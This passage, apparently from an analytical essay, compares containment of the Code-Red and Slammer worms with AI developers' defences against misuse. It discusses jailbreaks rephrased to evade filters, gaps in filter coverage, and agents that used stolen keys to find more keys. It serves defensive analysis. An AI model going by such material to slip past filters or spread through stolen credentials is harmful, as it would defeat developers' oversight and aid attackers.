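The first row is for keeping infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable computers after 24 hours, and the second is for keeping them to 10 per cent. But Moore and colleagues elsewhere give 18 minutes as the time needed for 1 per cent. All the times are based on the assumption that every uninfected computer joins the defence and learns of an infection at once.

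The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's speed. Code-Red tried random internet addresses, and about one in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer. At ten attempts a second, an infected computer would find a new victim about every 20 minutes. If the defence blocks each infected computer sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. A worm ten times as fast leaves about a tenth of the time. Blocking the worm's content allows a longer delay because identifying that content once protects against every infected computer.

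A much faster worm, Slammer, had appeared by the time the study came out. Slides by Stefan Savage, one of the study's authors, put Slammer's doubling time at about 8.5 seconds in 2003, compared with 40 minutes for Code-Red. At that rate, a worm would double 14 times before a two-minute response took effect, although Slammer slowed after about a minute because it was filling the available network connections.

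Moore and colleagues also tested a less complete defence, in which the 100 best-connected internet providers blocked the worm's content. These providers covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. When each infected computer made 100 attempts a second, the defence couldn't reliably keep infections below 18 per cent, even if it reacted in less than a second. The worm could keep spreading along the few unguarded routes. A filter that misses 0.1 per cent of harmful requests has a similar weakness, because reacting faster to the requests it catches doesn't stop the ones it misses.

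A short delay can turn a small worm outbreak into a huge one because each infected computer can infect others. The comparison fails here for most AI accounts, which don't create more accounts. The number of answers an attacker gets grows roughly in proportion to the delay, so a ban that comes twice as late may allow twice as much harm. The campaign in which agents used stolen keys to search for more keys is an exception. It could grow like a worm if each key led to more than one new key before its owner cancelled it.

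Harmful requests are also harder to recognise than copies of a worm. Moore and colleagues assumed that one description would match every copy, but noted that a worm could prevent this by repeatedly changing its form. People can phrase the same dangerous question in many ways, so blocking one successful jailbreak may leave others that still work. And while keeping infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable computers would have been a success against Code-Red, a novice who gets 1 per cent of 200,000 answers has 2,000, far more than the 90 in the example.

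An AI developer has an easier job in another respect. If a model runs only on computers the developer controls, the developer can filter every route to it without persuading 100 internet providers to cooperate.
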